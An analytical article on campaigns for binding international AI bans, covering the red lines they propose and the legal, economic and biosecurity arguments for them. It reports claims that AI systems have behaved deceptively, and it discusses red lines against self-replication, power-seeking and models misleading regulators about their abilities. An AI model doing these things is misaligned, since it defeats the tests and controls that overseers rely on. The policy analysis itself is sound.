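# Catastrophic risks cited to justify binding international bans on AI

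## What the calls for binding bans ask for and which dangers they name

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is an appeal to governments to agree on limits that no AI system or user may cross. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI launched it in September 2025, during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly. Over 200 public figures signed at the start. By the summer of 2026 the organisers counted more than 300, including 15 recipients of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The Global Call belongs to a series of appeals, dating from 2023, that name catastrophes AI might cause. Most of these appeals also ask for bans, and some ask for bans that bind states under international law.

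The Global Call's signatories write that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities and that this would make several dangers worse: engineered pandemics, widespread disinformation, large-scale manipulation of people (children included), threats to national and international security, mass unemployment, and systematic human rights violations. They also warn about loss of control. They argue that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively, that companies are giving them more autonomy anyway, and that many experts expect meaningful human control to get harder in the coming years. They therefore want an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

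The organisers explain in their notes to the letter that either of two outcomes would meet that deadline: a General Assembly resolution that welcomes a set of red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement by ministers of willing states that opens talks on a treaty. They did not expect a treaty to be in force by December. They chose 2026 because of the pace of AI development, and cite a forecast in which AI systems could copy themselves across the internet unaided as early as late 2025, with a median guess of 2027. In late November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

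### Red lines and three kinds of ban

The organisers define a red line as a specific prohibition on an AI use or behaviour that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, leading companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". The organisers count this pledge as a precedent, but it lets a company continue if it judges its own safeguards adequate, whereas a red line would require it to stop.

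A red line on AI is a binding ban only if it has legal force. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, have adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring. The recommendation sets a red line but, unlike a treaty, does not oblige states to obey or enforce it.

Bans also differ in what they forbid:

- **Use ban.** States forbid people to do something with an AI system. One of the Global Call's examples is nuclear command: no government may hand the decision to launch to a machine, however well the machine might perform.
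- **Capability ban.** States forbid anyone to release or run a system that can do, or does, a specified dangerous thing, such as helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The organisers speak here of "behaviours".
- **Development ban.** States forbid anyone to build a class of system at all. The usual target is superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work.

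*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a 2025 OECD AI policy blog post by supporters of the campaign, distinguishes between uses and behaviours. The post gives its authors' views, not the OECD's. In the case of impersonation, a use ban would allow a model that can imitate a particular person's voice but prohibit directing it to do so. A capability ban would require the developer to build the system so that it never passes itself off as human, even when a user orders it to.

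The duty therefore moves from the user to the developer, and it applies before release instead of after the fact. The blog calls for proof as strict as that required of nuclear power stations, whose operators must demonstrate extraordinarily low failure probabilities before they switch them on. It considers whether the developers of today's large language models could do the same and concludes that "probably they cannot", in which case they would have to redesign their models. Applied literally, this standard would keep many existing models off the market. A capability ban with a heavy enough burden of proof is nearly a ban on developing the current technology, and the letter's signatories leave open how heavy the burden should be.

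The organisers list six of their ten examples as uses and four as behaviours, but some do not fit neatly into either category. The "termination principle", listed as a behaviour, would ban the development of any system that people cannot immediately shut down once they lose control of it. One rule listed as a use would ban deploying systems that out-persuade human experts and that someone uses to manipulate large populations, so a breach requires both a capability and a use. The organisers say the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific red line. Scientists and diplomats are to settle the definitions later.

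### The appeals in order

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories hold that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who run companies that build the technology. The short text was meant to open up discussion because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, according to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The signatories did not explain how extinction would come about or ask for a ban. They mentioned pandemics and nuclear war only to indicate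 how important the risk is, and did not claim that AI would cause them.

Ten months later a smaller group supplied some of the missing steps. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Chinese and Western scientists, and the second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, with Hinton, Bengio and the Chinese Turing laureate Andrew Yao present. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) the participants proposed five:

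1. No system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying.
2. No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
3. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
4. No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
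5. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely, or how able, it is to cross the other four lines.

The fifth line differs from the others because it protects the tests they depend on. If a model can hide its abilities, a regulator who examines it learns little about self-copying or weapons.

The scientists also outlined how enforcement would work. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and developers would carry the burden of proof. A country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met the standard. The scientists also wanted developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

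All five lines concern what AI systems do, and none covers autonomous weapons or surveillance, where a state decides to use the machine. The wording is also less precise than the format suggests, because "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave the thresholds open to dispute. The OECD blog post singles out power-seeking as hard to test. It is unclear, for example, whether a system crosses the line if it obtains more computing power for a harmless task that its user set. The post treats self-replication as easier to define, since it involves identifiable actions. The organisers' summary, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), changes the meaning by saying that the scientists "advocate for prohibiting the development" of systems that can do these things, whereas two of the five lines, on power and on weapons, forbid only the conduct.

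The Global Call followed in September 2025. Its organisers turned a scientists' proposal into a diplomatic demand with a deadline, and they added harms that have little to do with AI escaping human control, such as disinformation and unemployment.

One month later, in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on extreme technological risks, released a statement that targets only superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety covered the statement in its newsletter. The statement itself names no dangers, but the accompanying text, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists economic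 displacement and disempowerment, loss of freedoms, erosion of dignity and human control, national security risks, and possibly human extinction.

This is the first of the four appeals in which the signatories ask for a plain ban on development, though even they disagree about how plain it is. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, describes it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. He has a point, since two conditions would lift the prohibition. But nobody has said who would certify a scientific consensus, or how, and until someone does, the prohibition has no end date. The signatories also don't say who should impose it, which later draft treaties and bills try to specify.

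The institute released a poll of Americans as evidence on the second condition. In it, 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, made the stronger claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure appears to count everyone except the 5% who support the status quo of unregulated development. It would include anyone who wants light regulation and a fast race, so the 64% figure is better evidence.

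### How the list changes

After the launch, the Global Call's organisers held six workshops in five countries over six months, with officials from the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark, among others. The list includes no officials from the United States or China. The organisers report that the same six areas of risk came up at every workshop: CBRN uplift (AI making it easier to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons), loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and children's safety.

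The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* is a longer record of one of these meetings, a closed session of the Athens Roundtable that brought together 76 experts from 16 countries in London on 4 December 2025. It lists seven risk domains, or eight in its annex, which lists children's safety separately. The table shows both lists alongside the four appeals.

| Danger | 2023 statement | IDAIS-Beijing, 2024 | Global Call letter, 2025 | Superintelligence appeal, 2025 (with press release) | Athens session, 2025 | Workshops' six domains |
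|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Yes | As "existential risks" | – | Yes | – | – |
| Loss of control | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemics or weapons of mass destruction | As a comparison | Yes | Engineered pandemics | – | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation or disinformation | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
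| Harm to children | – | – | Through manipulation | – | Yes | Yes |
| Violations of rights and freedoms | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Mass unemployment | – | – | Yes | As economic displacement | – | – |
| AI running critical infrastructure | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Security threats, unspecified | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |

Loss of control is the only danger on every list after 2023. Mass unemployment is in the Global Call's letter but in neither of the later workshop lists. The workshop lists give separate headings to cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, which the letter covers at most under "security concerns".

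One plausible reason is that the participants were looking for things to prohibit, and a prohibition needs an act that somebody can refrain from. Mass unemployment would result from countless lawful hiring and purchasing decisions, and none of the organisers' ten examples deals with it. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because mass surveillance is not among the six even though it is easy to state as a use ban, it is one of the ten examples, and the Athens participants gave human rights a domain of its own.

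The workshops are evidence that people already willing to discuss red lines, from a fair range of countries, accept these six domains as belonging on the list. They are weaker evidence for the organisers' claim that the domains "surfaced independently", which the organisers see as a potential convergence on what counts as unacceptable. The six are the organisers' own summary of meetings within their own campaign. The Future Society describes the Athens session as "directly informed" by the Global Call, so participants did not start from scratch. The session was held under a rule of non-attribution, so outsiders cannot check who supported what. The Athens list also adds two more domains to the six, infrastructure and human rights.

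There is much less agreement on what to ban. The Future Society notes that the specific red lines in its report "do not represent full consensus" but are ideas that gathered notable support. Some are sweeping. Under loss of control, participants discussed an outright ban on systems that update their own internal parameters in real time, and on giving advanced models access to large financial or cloud computing services. Under human rights, the proposals include a rule that no AI may decide a criminal sentence. The word "unacceptable" therefore covers both a grave injustice to one person and a pandemic, which are different kinds of reasons for a ban. Although the session grew out of a campaign for binding red lines, participants broadly agreed that governments are likely to avoid binding constraints for now, and preferred working through procurement rules, existing treaties and model laws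 to waiting for an ambitious new treaty.

The order of the dangers changed again in the appeals of 2026. In London, the IDAIS scientists put AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse first, and predicted that non-state actors with minimal technical capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Loss of control, which took up most of the Beijing list, was now one of the "broader" challenges to come. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that an assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders at the Vatican in July concentrated on the link between AI and nuclear weapons. In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines and warned that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over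 AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). That same month 22 political leaders signed a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They asked for mandatory testing and common standards but not bans, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*.

The most far-reaching request came on 4 December 2026, when a summit of Nobel Peace Prize laureates in Rome approved a declaration asking for a binding UN treaty based on the Global Call. That campaign endorses no specific red line, so the laureates chose their own, which Fera (2026) lists in *L'IA corre troppo*. They want to halt the development, testing and use of frontier AI, beginning with systems that can improve themselves, until independent evidence shows it to be safe. They would ban fully recursive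 self-improvement, in which each system builds a better successor, and keep systems off the internet until they pass safety review. They would also ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons and any further integration of AI into nuclear command.

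## How a danger becomes an argument for a binding international ban

Governments deal with most dangers through licensing, inspection, insurance and lawsuits, mostly within their own borders. Anyone who argues for a binding international ban has to show why these tools are not enough. Campaigners rarely set out the whole argument in one place, so the six conditions below are reconstructed from their texts and from work in law, economics and philosophy.

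1. The harm is very large. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), sets the bar at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.
2. Nobody can undo it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), argues that irreversible and catastrophic risks call for extra precautions.
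3. It crosses borders. The supporters of the Global Call who wrote *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* warn of financial crises and pandemics that a patchwork of national rules would not stop.
4. National law and liability cannot contain it. The economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), identifies the circumstances in which the threat of a lawsuit controls risk badly.
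5. Someone can define the line and detect a breach. The Global Call's supporters accept this too, and say that without precise definitions nobody can test or enforce a red line.
6. A ban does better than regulation, even after subtracting the benefits it gives up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that broad restrictions would forgo potential benefits, which is why most proposals to limit AI development plan for an end.

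A danger that meets only some of the conditions supports a weaker measure than a binding international ban. If the harm stays inside one country, a national ban is enough, and if cheap safeguards remove most of the risk, states need only a common safety standard. States also ban things on other grounds. For example, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists landmines alongside chemical and biological weapons as risks that treaties treat as intolerable, although landmines do not threaten 15% of humanity.

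### Why a state may accept a risk that the world should refuse

A state that hosts a dangerous project may collect most of the gain while the whole world shares the loss. Suppose the project brings its host a gain B, and with probability p it causes a global loss L, of which the host bears a share s. The host's expected loss is p × s × L, so a government that counts only the national interest stops the project only when p exceeds B/(sL). If nobody else gains, the world is better off stopping it as soon as p exceeds B/L. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) uses the same rule, a standard one in the economics of accidents, in its model: an activity should go ahead only if its benefit exceeds the expected loss.

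In an invented example, the gain B is $1 trillion, the worldwide loss L from a catastrophe is $200 trillion, and the host's share s of that loss is 10%. The host would lose $20 trillion in a catastrophe, so it stops only if the probability of one is above 5%. The world should stop if the probability is above 0.5%. If the true probability is 2%, the host goes ahead because it expects to gain $1 trillion and lose $0.4 trillion. The world expects to lose $4 trillion for the same gain.

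El Espectador's *ONU da alerta roja por uso de IA* (2026) reports that Türk, the UN human rights chief, made the same point about firms, writing that no company should decide alone which risks the world must accept. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) applies the point to Africa and the wider Global South, where most countries use frontier models without building them and yet may bear a disproportionate share of the risks. The commentary does not estimate that share, and its examples, which include fraud, disinformation and job losses, mostly fall well below Bostrom's threshold.

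Other countries would use the medicines and software that a powerful AI system produced, so the assumption that nobody else gains is unrealistic. If the rest of the world gains E, the world's threshold rises to (B + E)/L, while the host's stays the same.

| Gain to other states (E) | World should stop at | Host stops at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.5% | 5% | Host takes far too much risk |
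| $4 trillion | 2.5% | 5% | Host takes too much risk |
| $9 trillion | 5% | 5% | Host and world agree |
| $19 trillion | 10% | 5% | Host is too cautious |

At $9 trillion, the host gets a tenth of both the benefits and the loss, so its interests match the world's. A host takes too much risk only if its share of the benefits is larger than its share of the harm. That seems likely for a military advantage, which is valuable because others lack it, but much less obvious for general-purpose AI sold worldwide. The case for a ban on AI development therefore needs more support on this point than the case for a ban on a weapon.

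Rivalry gives campaigners a stronger reason for an international rule. If a competitor would build a similar system anyway, so that one state's restraint removed only half the danger, that state's threshold would double to 10%. The Global Call's supporters describe this as a "race to the bottom", and it remains a problem even for extinction, where every state would lose everything. A treaty would change the calculation by making each state's restraint depend on that of the others.

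Countries could also change it without a treaty. In a commentary summarised by PYMNTS in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, open their combined markets only to AI companies that pass safety tests and independent audits. In the example, if exclusion cost the host $0.6 trillion of its $1 trillion gain, its threshold would fall from 5% to 2%. The threat of exclusion would do little to deter a secret military project, which needs no foreign customers.

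Nobody knows p, although the reasoning above treats it as known. Engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail and attach a probability to each. Jackson and colleagues explain that this works poorly for AI systems, which operate in open-ended settings where nobody can specify the failures in advance, and that researchers on AI catastrophe have few methods for assigning probabilities to their scenarios. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement. El Espectador reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. At that level, even the selfish host in the example would stop. The uneven sharing of losses explains reckless governments only when p lies between the two thresholds. Above that range, a government that continues either doesn't believe the estimate or fears a rival.

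### Why the threat of a lawsuit is not enough

If a developer had to pay for all the harm its systems caused anywhere in the world, it would weigh the whole of L and a ban would be unnecessary. This incentive fails once the harm exceeds the developer's assets. In Shavell's illustration, a person with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has. He therefore takes up risky activities he should avoid and takes too little care in them. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

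A developer with $1 trillion in assets and a 2% chance of causing the $200 trillion loss would expect to pay at most $20 billion, although the expected damage is $4 trillion. Any profit above $20 billion would make the gamble worthwhile for the developer.

Voluntary insurance does not close the gap. Shavell shows that people whose assets fall below a critical level buy no cover, since most of the premium would pay for losses they would never bear themselves. A negligence rule, under which only the careless pay, works better because it gives even someone who could not pay in full a good reason to be careful: proper care frees them from liability. But a careful developer then pays nothing for accidents that happen anyway, and has no reason to give up an activity that stays dangerous however carefully people conduct it. Opponents of superintelligence say that developing it is such an activity.

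In the 1984 article, Shavell names four factors for choosing between liability and safety regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Inability to pay and the chance of escaping a suit both count heavily against liability for catastrophes. Victims may be unable to trace an attack to a particular model, and after extinction nobody would be left to sue. Knowledge favors liability, since developers usually understand their systems better than officials do.

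The Freiburg law professor Silja Vöneky says in Sonntagsblatt's interview *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky* (2026) that international law also does not yet settle adequately whether the company, the state or both would be liable if an AI model caused massive damage across borders. Kang (2026) reports in *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* that lawyers are sceptical about suing to prevent an AI catastrophe.

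These are good reasons to act before the harm occurs, but licensing does that too, and the failures of liability do not by themselves show that national regulators would also fail. The Global Call's supporters go further and claim that liability, fines and even criminal penalties "cannot deter behaviours that lead to irreversible loss of human control". They are right that no court could collect damages after such a loss, but a regulator could fine a company for skipping a safety test long before then.

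### What irreversibility adds

People can try a technology and withdraw it if it goes wrong, unless the harm is irreversible, in which case they have to learn before they act. Sunstein draws on the theory of financial options, in which an investor pays now to keep a choice open. Regulators who don't know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is should likewise give something up now to be able to prevent it later.

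Suppose there is a 90% chance that a technology is harmless, and a 10% chance that it is a dangerous kind with a one in five chance of causing the $200 trillion loss. The average probability of catastrophe is again 2%. With a gain of $1 trillion and no spillovers, building at once leaves the world $3 trillion worse off on average, while a permanent ban leaves it no better or worse off. A pause that costs $0.1 trillion and reveals which kind of technology it is leaves the world $0.8 trillion better off on average, because people can then build the technology only if it is harmless. These figures are invented. The pause beats the ban only if researchers learn something during it.

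Irreversibility is therefore a better argument for a ban with provisions for ending it than for a permanent one. Such provisions are hard to design. Finke examined arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone, and found that none states criteria for ending the whole treaty. For AI, he recommends a ban for a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for resuming development safely.

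Campaigners also need to say what they mean by "irreversible". Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time does not run backwards. The term can refer to lost flexibility or to a loss that is unique in kind. Extinction fits both meanings, while a cyberattack that closes banks for a month fits neither very well. A ban would also cause irreversible losses if patients died of a disease that AI would have helped to cure.

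### The objection that precaution forbids everything

That last point is the core of an objection in Sunstein (2003), *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk, and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein argues that this "leads in no direction at all", because regulation, inaction and everything in between create risks, so the principle forbids them all. It seems to give guidance only because people consider just some of the effects. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, notice vivid dangers more than dull ones, and neglect probability.

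A ban on advanced AI could delay medical research, weaken defences against attackers who ignore it, or give an advantage to a state that cheats. A strong precautionary principle would forbid the ban because of these risks.

Sunstein does not deny that a small chance of disaster can justify large expense, and his objection does not apply to weaker versions of the principle. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, which El Espectador's columnist applies to AI, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That is sensible, but judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires weighing costs and benefits, so this version favours a ban only if the ban passes that test. Vöneky argues that human rights law obliges states to reduce massive risks even when their probability is low or unclear. She describes a duty to regulate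 and wants treaties for that purpose, but these need not prohibit anything outright. The Global Call's supporters would place the burden of proof on developers, which is much closer to the strong form of the principle.

Their best defence comes from Sunstein's own later work, where he accepts special precautions against potentially catastrophic worst cases. This gives clear guidance if only one of the options could end in catastrophe. If the worst a ban can do is slow economic growth, precaution favours the ban. If a ban could also end in disaster, say because a secret military programme overtakes the open ones, precaution again counts against both options, and only a comparison of probabilities can settle the choice.

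Whether regulation is better than a ban depends on how far safeguards can reduce the risk. In Shavell's model, the relevant probability is the one that remains after the injurer has taken efficient care. If safeguards costing $0.1 trillion cut the 2% risk in the earlier example to 0.3%, the expected loss is $0.6 trillion, the world has a net gain of $0.3 trillion, and regulation is better. If the same safeguards cut the risk only to 1%, the expected loss is $2 trillion and a ban is better. Much of the dispute between those who would regulate AI and those who would prohibit it is about how much safeguards would reduce the risk, and neither side has much evidence.

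### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball, meaning that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

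Three features define that condition. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

Bostrom illustrates his hypothesis with "easy nukes". Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. He imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Any physics student could then have destroyed a city, and among millions of people some would have done it. Campaigners fear a similar outcome from AI that helps amateurs make biological weapons. Bostrom does not claim to know that his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable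 to be at all confident that it is false.

The hypothesis explains why ordinary national law might fail, but it is hard to use as an argument for a treaty. In Bostrom's story, the United States bans research in nuclear physics, and the ban fails because students guess the secret, spies carry it abroad and foreign scientists discover it for themselves. Bostrom argues that real protection against such inventions would require constant worldwide surveillance and far stronger global governance. Many people would consider that a catastrophe too, especially if the wrong government ran it.

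The world was spared because the material was hard to make. A ban on AI needs a similar bottleneck, and treaty drafters look for it in computer chips. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from the premise that a breakout to superintelligence must not happen "even once", anywhere. It controls chips but also limits research because, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains, better algorithms also drive progress. Inspectors can count chips, but the limits on research look more like Bostrom's failed ban on physics, because ideas can leak.

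### The trouble with exact thresholds

Even good inspectors need to know what to look for. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 named AI that automates AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Field, Douglas and Krueger also asked about red lines, which they defined more loosely than the Global Call does, as limits that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments.

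The participants were split on whether such lines are a good idea, and even supporters saw what the study calls a specification problem. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger, but nobody knows how to measure it. A particular benchmark score is easy to measure, but a system could reach it and be harmless, or fall short and be dangerous.

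Finke finds the same tension in the conditions for ending a treaty, where the easier a condition is to verify, the less accurately it tends to track the risk. Companies with a financial stake in the outcome would make this worse by working to satisfy the letter of the condition, whatever its purpose.

Participants had other doubts. A researcher at a leading company called verification "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would need unjustifiable surveillance. Another worried that a line could be drawn too early, blocking useful work, or too late to be of use. Several preferred requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research. According to the study's abstract, almost all participants favoured measures based on transparency, but in the results only five clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds.

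The interviews are better evidence of what the difficulties are than of how many researchers share them. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, the sample was not random, and a single author developed the categories for sorting the answers. The questions also concerned self-improvement, which may be the hardest case to specify, whereas a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons needs no benchmark. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that most existing prohibitions on general-purpose AI concern uses, and that about half of these name a way to detect breaches. The international debate centres instead on capabilities, where the specification problem is worst.

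Supporters reply that a red line can be useful before it is precisely defined. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* proposes to identify clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable conduct, then narrow the grey area between them case by case. The burden of proof would pass to developers only once little doubt remained. For power-seeking, the paper suggests either a ban on actions that leave an AI system with a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future" or a list of special cases. The general ban might prohibit an AI agent from installing a useful program on its user's orders. The list would be easier to apply, but it would omit any cases its drafters failed to foresee.

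Because nobody knows at what point further progress would produce superintelligence, the draft superintelligence treaty also forbids activities that "materially advance" toward it. With this margin, a small error in where the treaty draws the line still leaves room before the disaster. But the treaty also forbids a good deal of work that would never have led to superintelligence, and the loss of that work's benefits is an argument against the ban.

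## Engineered pandemics and other weapons of mass destruction

An engineered pandemic fits the case for a binding ban better than most other dangers do. It could kill millions of people in countries that had no part in causing it, and no court could undo the harm. States have already promised never to make biological or chemical weapons, so nobody has to persuade them that the outcome is unacceptable. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* give the example of a ban on deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction" or that violate the two conventions against biological and chemical weapons. Campaigners still have to show that AI makes such an attack much more likely or deadly, and the evidence for that is limited and mixed.

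### From intention to epidemic

An attack has six stages. The attacker has to want mass deaths, learn how to cause them, obtain materials and equipment, produce the agent, and release it. A contagious agent then has to spread from person to person.

AI could help an attacker most directly by supplying knowledge. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces a path from a capable model, through a malicious user, to the release of a biological agent. Chin knew of no credible claim that AI had suggested a previously unknown route to a biological weapon, so its role is mainly to help with steps of the existing route. Language models explain and troubleshoot, while biological design tools, trained on biological data, propose new molecules. Researchers disagree about how much language models add by themselves, and Chin sees a clearer risk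 in combining them with biological design tools.

Materials and production are harder for a chatbot to supply because they involve physical goods and hands-on skill, but automation may change this. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), was written by 15 experts who advise the organisation, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. It describes "cloud laboratories", which run experiments for remote customers, and "self-driving" ones, in which software also chooses the next experiment. A customer who combined such a service with AI that plans chemical syntheses could in principle have a complex molecule designed and made without handling any ingredients. Authorities who watch for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment would then see only part of the activity. Automated laboratories are still found mostly in advanced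 research, so this is a warning about where the technology is heading.

AI's effect on the other stages is less obvious. It might help an attacker plan a release, but how far a disease spreads depends on its biology and on how people and health services respond. Defenders can also use AI to spot outbreaks and develop vaccines.

AI that helps novices poses a different danger from AI that helps experts. AI might teach novices the basic skills they lack, which would increase the number of people who could attempt an attack. It might save experts time, help them fix a failed experiment or help them design a pathogen worse than any nature has produced. A safeguard that stops novices may do little against a trained team, and tests on novices are weak evidence of what that team could achieve.

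### Why contagious diseases dominate the argument

The 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States killed five people and sickened 17 others. According to Chin, investigators concluded that the attacker had expertise and highly sophisticated laboratory equipment. The death toll stayed low partly because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the attacker had to reach every victim directly.

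To kill ten times as many people with chemical weapons, a group must also make and deliver far more poison. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained chemists, but its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed just over a dozen people. A contagious disease spreads from person to person, so the attacker's effort is the same whether it kills a thousand people or 10 million. If ten people catch it and each infected person infects two others, the twentieth round of transmission alone brings more than 10 million new cases, though real epidemics slow down as people become immune or stay at home.

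Nuclear weapons can also kill on that scale, but advice cannot replace the scarce material needed to build them. Radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material, would probably do more harm through fear and expense than through deaths. Campaigners usually group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN, but the argument from catastrophe depends almost entirely on biological weapons.

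Chemical misuse still matters. The OPCW experts cite a study in which researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model and got tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very toxic, some related to known chemical warfare agents. But these were computer predictions, and someone would still have had to make and use the chemicals. States would struggle to justify a ban on AI help with chemical weapons by the number of likely deaths, but they can point to their long-standing rejection of such weapons.

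### A worked example

The expected number of deaths per year is the product of four numbers: how many people are capable of an attack, what share of them try each year, how often an attempt succeeds, and how many people die in a successful attack. Jackson and colleagues describe a model of AI-enabled cyberattacks that uses much the same four terms.

Suppose that 1,000 people are capable, one in 100,000 of them tries each year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and a success kills 10 million people. Then

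1,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/10 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths a year.

All of these figures are invented. They imply one successful attack every thousand years on average. Ten million deaths would exceed Chin's threshold for a catastrophe, which is several million, but would be little more than 0.1% of humanity, far below the 15% that Bostrom requires. An attack that killed only 100 people would have to succeed 100,000 times as often to cause the same expected loss, which is a reason to worry about contagion.

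Suppose AI raises the number of capable people tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000. If nothing else changes, expected deaths also rise tenfold, to 100,000 a year. But the 9,000 additional people may differ from the original 1,000.

| Change from the starting case | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| 9,000 newcomers, just like the experts | 100,000 |
| 9,000 newcomers, equally willing, a tenth as successful | 19,000 |
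| 9,000 newcomers, ten times as willing, a tenth as successful | 100,000 |
| No newcomers, but AI doubles the experts' success rate | 20,000 |

People who could build a biological weapon only with AI's help are likely to be less skilled than today's experts, since they will probably make more mistakes that AI doesn't catch. It is harder to guess how willing they would be to build one. Most people who can do so now spent years in training, have careers to lose and work among colleagues who might notice. The newcomers could be much more willing than these experts if AI mainly helps people who are already looking for a way to kill, but nearly all of them will be harmless if it instead spreads biological skills among students and hobbyists.

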